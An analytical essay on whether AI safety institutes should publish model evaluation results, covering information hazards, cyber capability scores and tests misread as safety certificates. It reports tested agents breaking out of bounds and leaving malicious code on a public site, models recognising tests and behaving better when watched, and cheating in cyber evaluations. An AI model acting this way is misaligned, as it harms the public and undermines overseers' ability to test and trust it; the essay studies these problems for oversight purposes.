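The result of the cost comparison can depend heavily on which model V4 Pro is compared with. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Across seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28. The tasks and dates differ, so both results may be right.

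CAISI chose a cheap competing model, which made the comparison hard for DeepSeek, but its selection rule also excluded weaker American models that might have been even cheaper. Because CAISI published the rule, anyone who disagrees with it can try a different one.

The best support for the eight-month figure comes from other testers. AISI found that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on narrow cyber tasks. On a simulated company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model even at release. AISI added that it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found a similar gap for a different Chinese model, GLM-5.3. These checks cover only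 cyber, and AISI works closely with CAISI. Still, at least in that field, a lag of five to eight months looks much more plausible than DeepSeek's figure of two.

Some of CAISI's published work suggests that it isn't trying to make Chinese models look bad. In the July report, CAISI found that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, after finding that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

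### AISI's report on its own accident

Candour was harder for AISI in July 2026, when agents it was testing acted against real people. Its security staff noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. On 4 August, AISI published an account that partly blamed itself.

AISI admitted to failings that reflect badly on an institute whose job is to test dangerous models safely. It had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it had allowed internet access based on a risk judgement that it "did not revisit" quickly enough as models improved. It wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

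The report gave enough detail for others to check. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, including one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure, nine runs out of 43. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the test conditions and AISI has an interest in blaming the model, so their agreement makes the count more believable. The totals also show that having more runs doesn't by itself explain Mythos 5's much worse record.

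AISI then reported on whether it had kept its promises. On 1 October, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour.

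There are reasons to discount AISI's admission a little. The agent had left malicious code on a public website and a stranger had caught it, so the story might have come out anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own a few days earlier, which made it easier for AISI to do the same. Out-Law News reported that some commentators suspected the companies of a publicity stunt to show how powerful their models were. AISI could attract a milder suspicion of this kind, because a frightening incident strengthens the case for funding it.

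AISI also remains the main judge of its own conduct. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but METR doesn't seem to have published one by early December. AISI also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour. That search will be a better test of its openness, because outsiders are much less likely to know about those cases already.

### The suspicion of favouritism in the United States

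Under EO 14409, readers have neither a record of findings nor a method to judge, so officials have no way to show that they decided a case honestly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in August 2026 that the lack of information invites speculation about cronyism. If the government approves a model, people may suspect that the developer has friends in the White House or that evaluators overlooked a flaw. If it blocks one, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models, they may suspect a political grudge.

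The Cato Institute accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. That seems right, except that a developer that knew the exact threshold for "covered" status could tune a model to fall just below it, much as banks might exploit a model they could see. The government could keep that number secret and publish the rest of the definition and the criteria.

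The institute goes too far when it calls a framework like this worse than none, because it assumes that testing serves only to reassure the public. A secret assessment can also warn the NSA about a dangerous model and give power grid operators time to prepare, even if nobody else believes it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have the secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

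This would probably catch technical errors. It would do less about favouritism, because the centres depend on contracts from the government, which the sceptics distrust. The published criteria might help more, since a company that met them and was still refused could say so.

A second proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would move testing further from both developers and the government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, instead of letting developers pick their own. The memo argues that Congress shouldn't rely on a federal agency to do the testing because recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent. But the funding would come from fees paid by developers who opt in, and the government would oversee the clearinghouse.

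The administration has said little in reply beyond citing exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. One of these protects internal deliberations, and US courts generally limit it to advice given before a decision, which excludes the rules an agency then applies. The exemptions may lawfully justify withholding the framework, but they give a developer's rivals no reason to believe that officials applied it fairly.

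## Which findings are dangerous to publish

Outsiders need to see much of an evaluator's work to check it, and some of that work could also help people misuse a model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave this kind of problem its usual name in *Information Hazards*, where he defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The paper catalogues the ways this can happen but doesn't weigh them against the benefits of openness, so it is more useful for sorting findings than for deciding what to do with them.

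Some of the hazards Bostrom lists come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others come from an idea alone, since a skilled person who learns that something is possible may work out the details. He also describes attention hazards, which come from drawing attention to facts that are already public. A would-be attacker has many options and little idea which are any good. If a government concentrates its public discussion on defending against viruses, that person may conclude that viruses are worth considering. "It's already on the internet" is therefore a weaker defence of publication than it sounds. But Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

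The danger of publishing a finding depends on whom it would help, what they would learn that they couldn't already find out, and whether anyone could undo the harm. Evaluation results can include test items, capability levels, safeguard weaknesses and the expert knowledge built into biological and chemical tests. These kinds of information differ a lot on these points.

### Test items and capability levels

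Published test items help AI developers more than they help attackers. Suppose that a model can answer 60 questions out of 100 without having seen them, and that its training data included the answers to 20 of the others. It will score 80, and nobody can tell from the score that it had seen those 20 answers. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the score can also be too low, since a developer who wants a reassuring result could train the model to fail or refuse the published questions. Either way, the test becomes less accurate. Evaluators can't withdraw items that people have copied, but they can write new ones.

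*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding a large proportion of test questions, because developers can use released ones to generate similar training material. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the released and withheld questions to see whether it has memorised any of the released ones.

Cyber test items lose their value quickly even if nobody leaks them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that the industry was already redesigning how it measures these skills. Once every leading model can solve a task, the task no longer separates one model from another. An evaluator then loses little by publishing it, as long as the task itself isn't hazardous.

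A published capability level could help an attacker choose a model. Someone who reads that one model completes a simulated attack six times in ten, and that another never does, saves some time and money. If both models are on sale, the attacker could have learned this by trying them. But outsiders can't try an unreleased or restricted model, so the score may be their first solid evidence of what it can do. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a risk estimate in the wrong hands may become a reason to seek unauthorised access to a model. She also thinks leaked results could guide rivals towards research they wouldn't have considered promising. She was writing about leaks of information that governments share with one another, and publication would spread that information much further.

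A government can't take back a ranking once attackers have seen it, but the ranking goes out of date within months. If a closed model gets a worrying score, its developer can also limit who may use its cyber abilities. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because, as AISI pointed out in July, monitoring users, banning them and withdrawing a model all depend on controlling access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights.

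Attackers seem to choose between models without much help from governments. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw inside one operation when the attacker's AI agent accidentally exposed its own files. The attacker combined several AI platforms and relied mainly on DeepSeek for the attack phase. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to misuse Claude in seven areas, including cyber operations and biology, between December 2025 and August 2026. No public case seems to link an attacker's choice of model to a government report, although attackers rarely explain their choices.

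### Safeguard weaknesses and expert knowledge

News that a model's safeguards are weak mainly helps people who would otherwise have given up. Suppose someone thinks that each day spent trying to get past a model's refusals has a 2 percent chance of success. They would expect to need about 50 days, and most people wouldn't start. But they might if they read that testers got past the refusals in a few hours. The testers have revealed no technique, but the attacker now knows that the effort will probably succeed.

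Publishing a jailbreak technique would be much more dangerous than reporting that a model has a weakness. ISED says that releasing everything about a jailbreak evaluation would amount to publishing a step-by-step playbook, and suggests sharing those details only with trusted parties, such as the developer or other government testers. A standard benchmark may make it easier to publish how serious a weakness is without describing it. According to Axios, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on one that grades a jailbreak by what an attacker can achieve with it, as well as by whether it works.

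The developer of a closed model can usually repair a weak safeguard. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 apparently followed another company's tip about a loophole in the models' limits on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned less than three weeks later. If the models had stayed on sale during that time, announcing the loophole would have encouraged people to use it. After a repair, a general account of what went wrong does little harm unless other models share the flaw.

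A weakness in an open-weight model is permanent, but attackers learn less from reading about it because they can already assume the safeguards are removable.

Some biological and chemical tests are themselves hazardous. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, specialists may have to write questions about how to make one, along with the correct answers. Publishing these would help someone who wants to make a weapon but lacks the training. Each fact may already be in a library, but the specialists have picked out the facts that matter and confirmed they are right, which an amateur would find very hard to do. The harm would be permanent, because people would keep copies and the biology won't change. ISED suggests that evaluators instead explain how they built and checked such a dataset, possibly with synthetic sample questions.

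Detailed results carry some of the same risk, because they reveal much more than an overall score. If an evaluator published exactly which steps of a biological task novices fail at, and which of those a model helps with, readers would learn where the obstacles are.

### Bank runs and misuse

Secrecy about bank examinations guards against bank runs, a danger that AI models don't pose. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 billion and has loans that will bring in $100 billion over time, but only $85 billion if it has to sell them in a hurry. The bank is sound if it has time to collect on the loans. If a worrying report leads all its depositors to withdraw at once, it has to sell in a hurry and can't pay them all. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first, even if they think the report is too gloomy. Of Bostrom's categories, the closest to a bank run is the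 norm hazard, in which true information upsets expectations that people have to share for an arrangement to work, as in his example of money.

Publishing a bad result about an AI model doesn't change the model's abilities, though it may change who uses the model and what they try to do with it. An AI evaluator therefore usually needs to hide only the parts that would direct or equip an attacker, whereas a bank supervisor who fears that publication would cause a run has a reason to hide the whole result.

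However, the case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for banks in one respect. A bank run happens only if many depositors withdraw their money at once, so a government can prevent one by reassuring most of them, as the offer of public capital helped to do in 2009. Misuse of an AI model may take only one capable reader, and official reassurance won't stop that person. If a finding would help one person kill a great many others, an evaluator has a better reason for permanent secrecy than a bank supervisor ever does.

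Delaying publication is useful when someone will use the time to fix the problem. A bank can raise capital, a developer can repair a safeguard, and a software company can patch its products. Once they have done so, there is no more reason to wait. Delay doesn't help with instructions for making a biological weapon, which would be about as dangerous in ten years. It can do harm before an open-weight release, because defenders lose time to prepare while a developer such as Moonshot or Z.ai releases the model on schedule.

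### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a model that most people couldn't use. Even close allies of the United States such as Canada, Australia and New Zealand got access only in early June, according to *Noteworthy* (2026), a commentary on EO 14409 by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. By contrast, when AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, which would make the model available to everyone.

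Both reports use AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with ten attempts and the same computing limit, so those results are reasonably comparable. A dash means the report gives no result.

| Published result | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete simulated attacks | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 17 |
| Success on expert-level hacking tasks | 73 percent | – |
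| ExploitBench score | – | 32 percent |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code | – | 0 of 41 |
| Safeguards | – | Did not prevent attempts at offensive cyber work |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulated attack. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network that included industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial equipment. AISI also reported that the model's performance was still improving at the largest computing budget the testers allowed. That caveat is important for interpreting the score, but it could also encourage an attacker to spend more on computing.

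Most attackers gained little from the report, because they couldn't use the model. Thieves gained more, since a government had confirmed that the model was worth stealing, although Anthropic had already announced it. Defenders got a warning and advice to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. This advice was standard, but a security manager could now cite a government finding when asking for money to follow it.

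Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and completed the same simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Organisations that acted on the April warning therefore had a little over three months before a model that anyone would soon be able to download could complete the attack even once. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to establish the true rate, and failed attempts on a real network might alert its owners.

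Defenders can't fix much in four days, but the July assessment helped them set priorities. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. A defender could conclude that Kimi K3 made attacks on weak networks easier but was still some way behind the best closed models.

Attackers learned from the report that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, and that its safeguards wouldn't hinder them. The model had already been out for a week, so they could have discovered both by using it. They learned nothing new from the test items either, because ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The report did draw attention to the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reported that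 the model had helped with offensive work "without pushback".

American policymakers probably gained the most from the assessment's publication. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how Kimi K3's release started a new debate about whether to restrict Chinese models, and policymakers now had measurements to use in it. Publication also gave Moonshot a last chance to postpone releasing the weights or improve the safeguards. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. The assessment was worth publishing, mainly because it disclosed very little that attackers couldn't find out themselves.

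### The security case for classification

In August, Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether officials were keeping their testing framework private for national security reasons. Even so, the case for classifying results is strong.

Published scores can reveal what a government is able to detect. Suppose the NSA tests models on software flaws it has kept secret. Its scores would be evidence of what kinds of flaws those are. A foreign government could run the same models on its own tests, compare the results, and estimate how hard the American tests are and what they miss. It could then tune its own model to look harmless to American testers. It would learn very little from one score, but more from a long series.

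An official ranking of models by score would also help a hostile state choose which developer to target, because its intelligence service can attempt only a limited number of thefts of model weights. Senator Budd wants CAISI to publish more, but he also wrote in a letter that the government can't ignore "the risk of exfiltration of technology by our adversaries" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Keeping a result secret can also give the government a head start. A column in Semafor argued that the real use of early testing is to show the government what's coming, which could be strategically valuable for both attack and defence. If officials learn that an unreleased model can find a new kind of flaw, they can fix their own networks before anyone else knows to look for it. Officials who are unsure about a result also have a reason to wait, because they can't take it back once it's published.

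### How far the replies succeed

Keeping evaluation results secret is easy to defend before a model's release, when only its developer, the government and a few partners have seen it. EO 14409 is mostly about models at this stage. The argument for secrecy is much weaker once the model is released, because users can then see much of what it can do.

Developers also publish similar figures themselves. James Sanders, one of the CNAS researchers, says the classified benchmarking process is unusual because evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their results and methods, including for cyber risks. If a developer has already published a model's cyber scores, hiding the government's scores protects very little.

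One argument for publishing government results is that people trust them more than a company's. Attackers might trust them more too. But an attacker can easily test a released model, while a hospital deciding how urgently to update its systems usually can't. Independent confirmation is therefore more useful to the hospital than to the attacker.

Neither point deals with the risk of exposing what the NSA can detect. A government can reduce that risk by using two sets of tests. CAISI and AISI could publish results from benchmarks that reveal no secrets, such as ExploitBench, while the NSA classifies its results on flaws that only it knows about. The public would lose some information about the most advanced capabilities, but much less than if the government classified everything.

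The need to warn defenders is probably the best reason to publish cyber results. Officials can give classified briefings to large banks and power companies, but hardly to every small firm, local council and clinic. AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, which such organisations often have. Defenders also have less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. AISI found that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Withholding a finding for 30 days would use up about a seventh to a quarter of those 4 to 7 months.

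Defenders of classification can answer that a clinic needs software patches more than it needs a model's evaluation score. EO 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, so the government could protect people without telling them which model prompted the work. Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, points out that many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the best practice of a decade ago, so a warning alone won't protect them. But people still have to install the patches, and they are more likely to hurry if they know why. The clearinghouse also can't protect people from a flaw that the government keeps for its own attacks.

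On balance, governments should normally publish overall cyber results for released models, and keep back methods, unrepaired weaknesses and tests that reveal secret knowledge.

### Why biology is different

An official score showing that a model's biological advice is reliable would give novices information they couldn't get by using the model. Unlike a hacker, who can see at once whether a piece of code works, a novice who asks a model about a pathogen can't easily tell whether the answer is right, and a wrong answer may waste months. CAISI didn't check whether GLM-5.2's biological answers were correct, which made its assessment less informative but also safer to publish.

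Governments have published biology results before, including results for named models in 2024. Those models were far weaker and often made mistakes, so their results are a poor guide to what is safe to publish about a model that rarely makes them.

Public warnings also achieve less in biology than in software. A software company may be able to patch a flaw within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Officials can privately brief those who could do most with an early warning, such as health agencies, vaccine makers and companies that manufacture DNA to order, because there are few of them. Legislators and voters still need to know roughly how capable the models have become. They can learn this from a general statement, such as AISI's 2024 comparison of unnamed models with people who have PhD-level training.

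EO 14409 departs from this pattern by classifying the testing of cyber capabilities, where defenders can make good use of a warning. As Sanders notes, it doesn't cover biological risks, though officials may be protecting biological results in other ways. The Brennan Center says the release of Mythos helped motivate the order, so the order's focus on cyber probably reflects what worried officials that spring more than a general judgement about which findings are most dangerous.

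## When published scores are read as safety certificates

A finding can mislead readers even if it doesn't help attackers. Readers may mistake a reassuring result for an official statement that the model is safe, which no government tester has offered to make.

### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a statement by a responsible body that a product meets a standard for a stated use. In Britain's MOT test, for example, a garage checks one identified car against legal minimum standards for driving on public roads, and the car passes or fails. The certificate lasts a year. Drivers can look up what it covers, which doesn't include the condition of the engine.

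An AI evaluation result provides very little of the assurance that a safety certificate does. No agreed standard sets how many simulated attacks a model may complete before it is too dangerous to sell, so a model can't pass or fail. Evaluators don't know whether a hospital or a teenager will use the model. The developer may also replace it a month later and keep the name.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) said in February 2024 that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", and it did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate. That October, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as "too nascent" for evaluations to work as certification.

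Bank stress tests come closer to certificates, because supervisors set the capital thresholds before they see the results. AISI said in 2024 that it was identifying capability thresholds and that it, too, wanted to define in advance which results would cross them. But a model that stays below such a threshold has only avoided triggering one kind of warning, and it could still be a poor choice for many uses.

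### From a clean result to a safe product

Testers look in a limited number of places for a limited time, so finding no dangerous behaviour doesn't show that a model has none. Even a harmless model can be part of a dangerous product, since a company may connect it to patient records or let it send payments.

Testers can easily miss a danger in an area they didn't examine. AISI found that performance varied greatly even between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind was not enough to judge how much help a model might give with another. The European bank stress test of July 2011 left a much larger gap. It measured capital, not liquidity, and the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed it comfortably. Governments had to rescue Dexia that October when it could no longer borrow enough short-term money.

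Testers' effort also varies. Under a scheme AISI outlined in 2024, a light round of automated tests takes a few days and gives low confidence that testers have seen the most a model can do. Full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, and AISI planned to reserve it for models with worrying results in quicker tests. A buyer who knows only that AISI tested a model can't tell which kind of testing it had.

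An AI agent's score depends heavily on its computing budget. Testers limit how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that when the institute raised this limit, about 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network with less than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported zero completed attacks for every model, including Mythos Preview.

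AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI increased the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained in May 2026 that the institute had chosen the small budget because without it the newest models solved too many of the tasks for it to calculate a horizon. Both figures are valid, but the 2-hour figure is useful for comparing models over time and is a poor guide to what an attacker with money could do.

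If a model's results are still improving when testers stop, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. On a set of health questions, by contrast, the scores of every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget, so a larger budget would have changed little. Evaluators can show readers which case applies by publishing scores at several budgets instead of one.

### The version and the safeguards

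AISI's April report on Mythos Preview described an early version of the model. When AISI tested a newer version in May, it completed the attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. It also completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had given its partner companies the stronger version in April. A partner that relied on AISI's first report was therefore reading about a weaker model than the one it was using.

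With only ten attempts, some of the rise from 3 to 6 may have been luck. If both versions had been equally capable, a gap of three or more would still have appeared about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a clear difference between the versions. The early one was close to GPT-5.5, while the later one was about seven months ahead of the trend. Some people who argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had been quoting results for the early version, and they were right about that version.

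Readers also can't assume that an upgraded model will be at least as capable as the last version at everything. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set, so an old result isn't a reliable minimum for any given skill.

Some versions reach the market before AISI has tested them. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic may have refused because the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. Readers of AISI's findings on Mythos 5 had no comparable official result for the version that replaced it.

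Safeguards cause a similar mismatch. AISI ran its July tests of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models such as Fable 5, so a Fable 5 customer who applied the results to that product would probably overestimate its danger. A test with the safeguards on can lead readers to underestimate the danger, because anyone who gets around them will have a more dangerous model than the one tested.

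### Models that recognise a test

In AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96 percent doesn't by itself make the results worthless. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. It looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had affected a specific choice, and found them in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic mainly for giving little or no estimate of how that awareness changed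 the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The models were older, so the size of the effect may have changed since, but the result is consistent with models behaving better when they think someone is checking.

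In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated AI laboratories as research assistants and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no such attempts. But the models could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers asked them to, which makes the result less reassuring. Citing the result without this caveat is misleading.

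Evaluators can try to disguise their tests, but it isn't easy. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

These problems matter less when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, because completing an attack shows that it can, whether or not it suspects a test. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have held back. Successes also need checking, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may not have the skill the task was supposed to measure. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

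### How much a pass is worth

These weaknesses affect what a reader can conclude from a published score. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. A test catches 70 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, and the evaluator honestly publishes every result. On average, the test flags 7 dangerous models and misses 3. It also flags 4.5 of the 90 harmless models and passes the other 85.5. Of the 88.5 models that pass, 3 are dangerous, or about 3.4 percent.

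Now suppose that most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 30 percent of them.

| Invented example, per 100 models | Test catches 70% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 3 | 7 |
| Harmless models that pass | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a pass | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a flag | 61% | 40% |

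Before the test, any model had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A pass on the weaker test lowers that only to 7.6 percent, while a flag raises it to 40 percent, so bad results deserve much more attention than good ones.

Testing again helps only if the second test has different blind spots. If its errors are independent of the first test's, a model that passes both versions of the 70 percent test has about a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the same 3 dangerous models recognise both tests, the chance is about 3.6 percent, slightly higher than after one test, because the second test catches no more dangerous models but wrongly removes a few more harmless ones.

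Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of ten failures = (1 − p)^10

A result of zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. At that rate, all ten attempts would fail about 5 percent of the time. To bring the bound down to 3 percent, testers would need about 100 attempts without a success.

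Epoch AI noted in June that every model except the newer Mythos Preview scored zero in ten on AISI's second network. A reader could easily take that to mean that these models can't do it. The 26 percent upper bound on their success rate also allows only for chance, not for a budget that was too small or a model that was holding back.

### How readers take official results

Investors seem to interpret official results with some care. Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques (2022), in *The Certification Role of the EU-Wide Stress Testing Exercises*, studied how share prices responded to the European stress tests of 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, with an average of 37 listed banks in each. The study began as a European Central Bank working paper, and two of the three researchers work at the bank. They use "certification role" to mean that publication helped investors tell stronger banks from weaker ones,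 which is a much weaker claim than saying the tests certified any bank as safe.

The day before publication, a bank's share price movements were only weakly linked to the capital ratio it was about to receive in the adverse scenario. The day after, the link was much stronger, and each additional percentage point of projected capital went with abnormal returns about 0.34 percentage points higher. For the top third of banks, returns rose by 0.18 percentage points around publication, and the variance of returns, a measure of how much the price moves around, fell by 28 percent. For the bottom third, returns fell by 0.80 percentage points and variance rose by 19 percent.

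So investors used the results as grades and didn't treat every bank that passed as equally sound. Durrani and colleagues can't show that investors trusted the grades the right amount, since prices would also move if investors trusted them too much. Investors also have a common measure and money at stake, unlike most readers of AI evaluations.

Ordinary users may respond more to the existence of an official mark than to the scores themselves. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased both their trust in AI products and their willingness to use them. A label claims to certify something, so the finding applies to published test results only if people mistake them for certification. That mistake is probably fairly likely when people read that the government tested a model.

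Professional readers can also draw too much comfort from a report. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *That Mythos moment* that UK AISI's April evaluation had confirmed part of what Anthropic claimed and had "debunked extreme fears", because Mythos was not yet a push-button weapon. That fairly described how the early version had performed. But AISI had cautioned that the model's failure on the second network did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, and a month later the newer version completed that network.

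Even the word "clear" can mislead readers. The Decoder's headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* referred to simulations run by "Britain's AI safety agency". According to the article, the model had successfully carried out the attacks, but someone who saw only the headline could think it had passed a safety inspection.

### When a high danger score works as advertising

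Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a high danger score as a recommendation. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, some critics dismissed the restriction as a publicity move. That charge became harder to sustain after AISI, a government body, found that the model's abilities were real. But AISI also found that the model was the first to complete the attack, and this official finding gave Anthropic publicity it could not have bought.

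A customer can rightly conclude that such a model is very capable, but not that it must be the best choice for defending a company's own systems. Epoch AI distinguished between finding flaws in software and turning known flaws into working attacks, two skills that people tended to conflate. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in turning known flaws into attacks. The evidence for an advance in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

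The security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at detecting flaws in code but mediocre at judging whether a command was safe to run, according to The Decoder's summary of its tests. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A buyer who looked only at AISI's attack scores would have learned none of this, because AISI was measuring danger and had no reason to compare value for money.

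Evaluators can make their scores less useful as advertising by reporting safeguards and the model's conduct next to its capability. A result such as "Completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts" is easy to boast about, but less so if evaluators state in the same paragraph how often the model went beyond its instructions.

### Wording, expiry dates and bans

The simplest remedy is to put the limits of a result into the sentence that states it. AISI did this well in May, when it explained that one time-horizon figure meant Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if it ran in AISI's own set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resembled those in AISI's collection. The wording is clumsy, but it would be hard to mistake for a safety certificate.

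A clean result needs the same treatment. An evaluator could write: "In ten attempts, with safeguards off and a budget of 100 million tokens, the version we received in April did not complete the attack. Its true success rate under these conditions could be as high as 26 percent." A journalist who shortens that to one clause will probably still write that the model "did not complete" the attack, which is better than calling it "safe".

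Confidence intervals also help, mainly by discouraging people from reading too much into small differences. The usual 95 percent interval is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10. But an interval covers only the uncertainty from random sampling, and readers can mistake it for a complete account, so evaluators have to describe the other limits in words.

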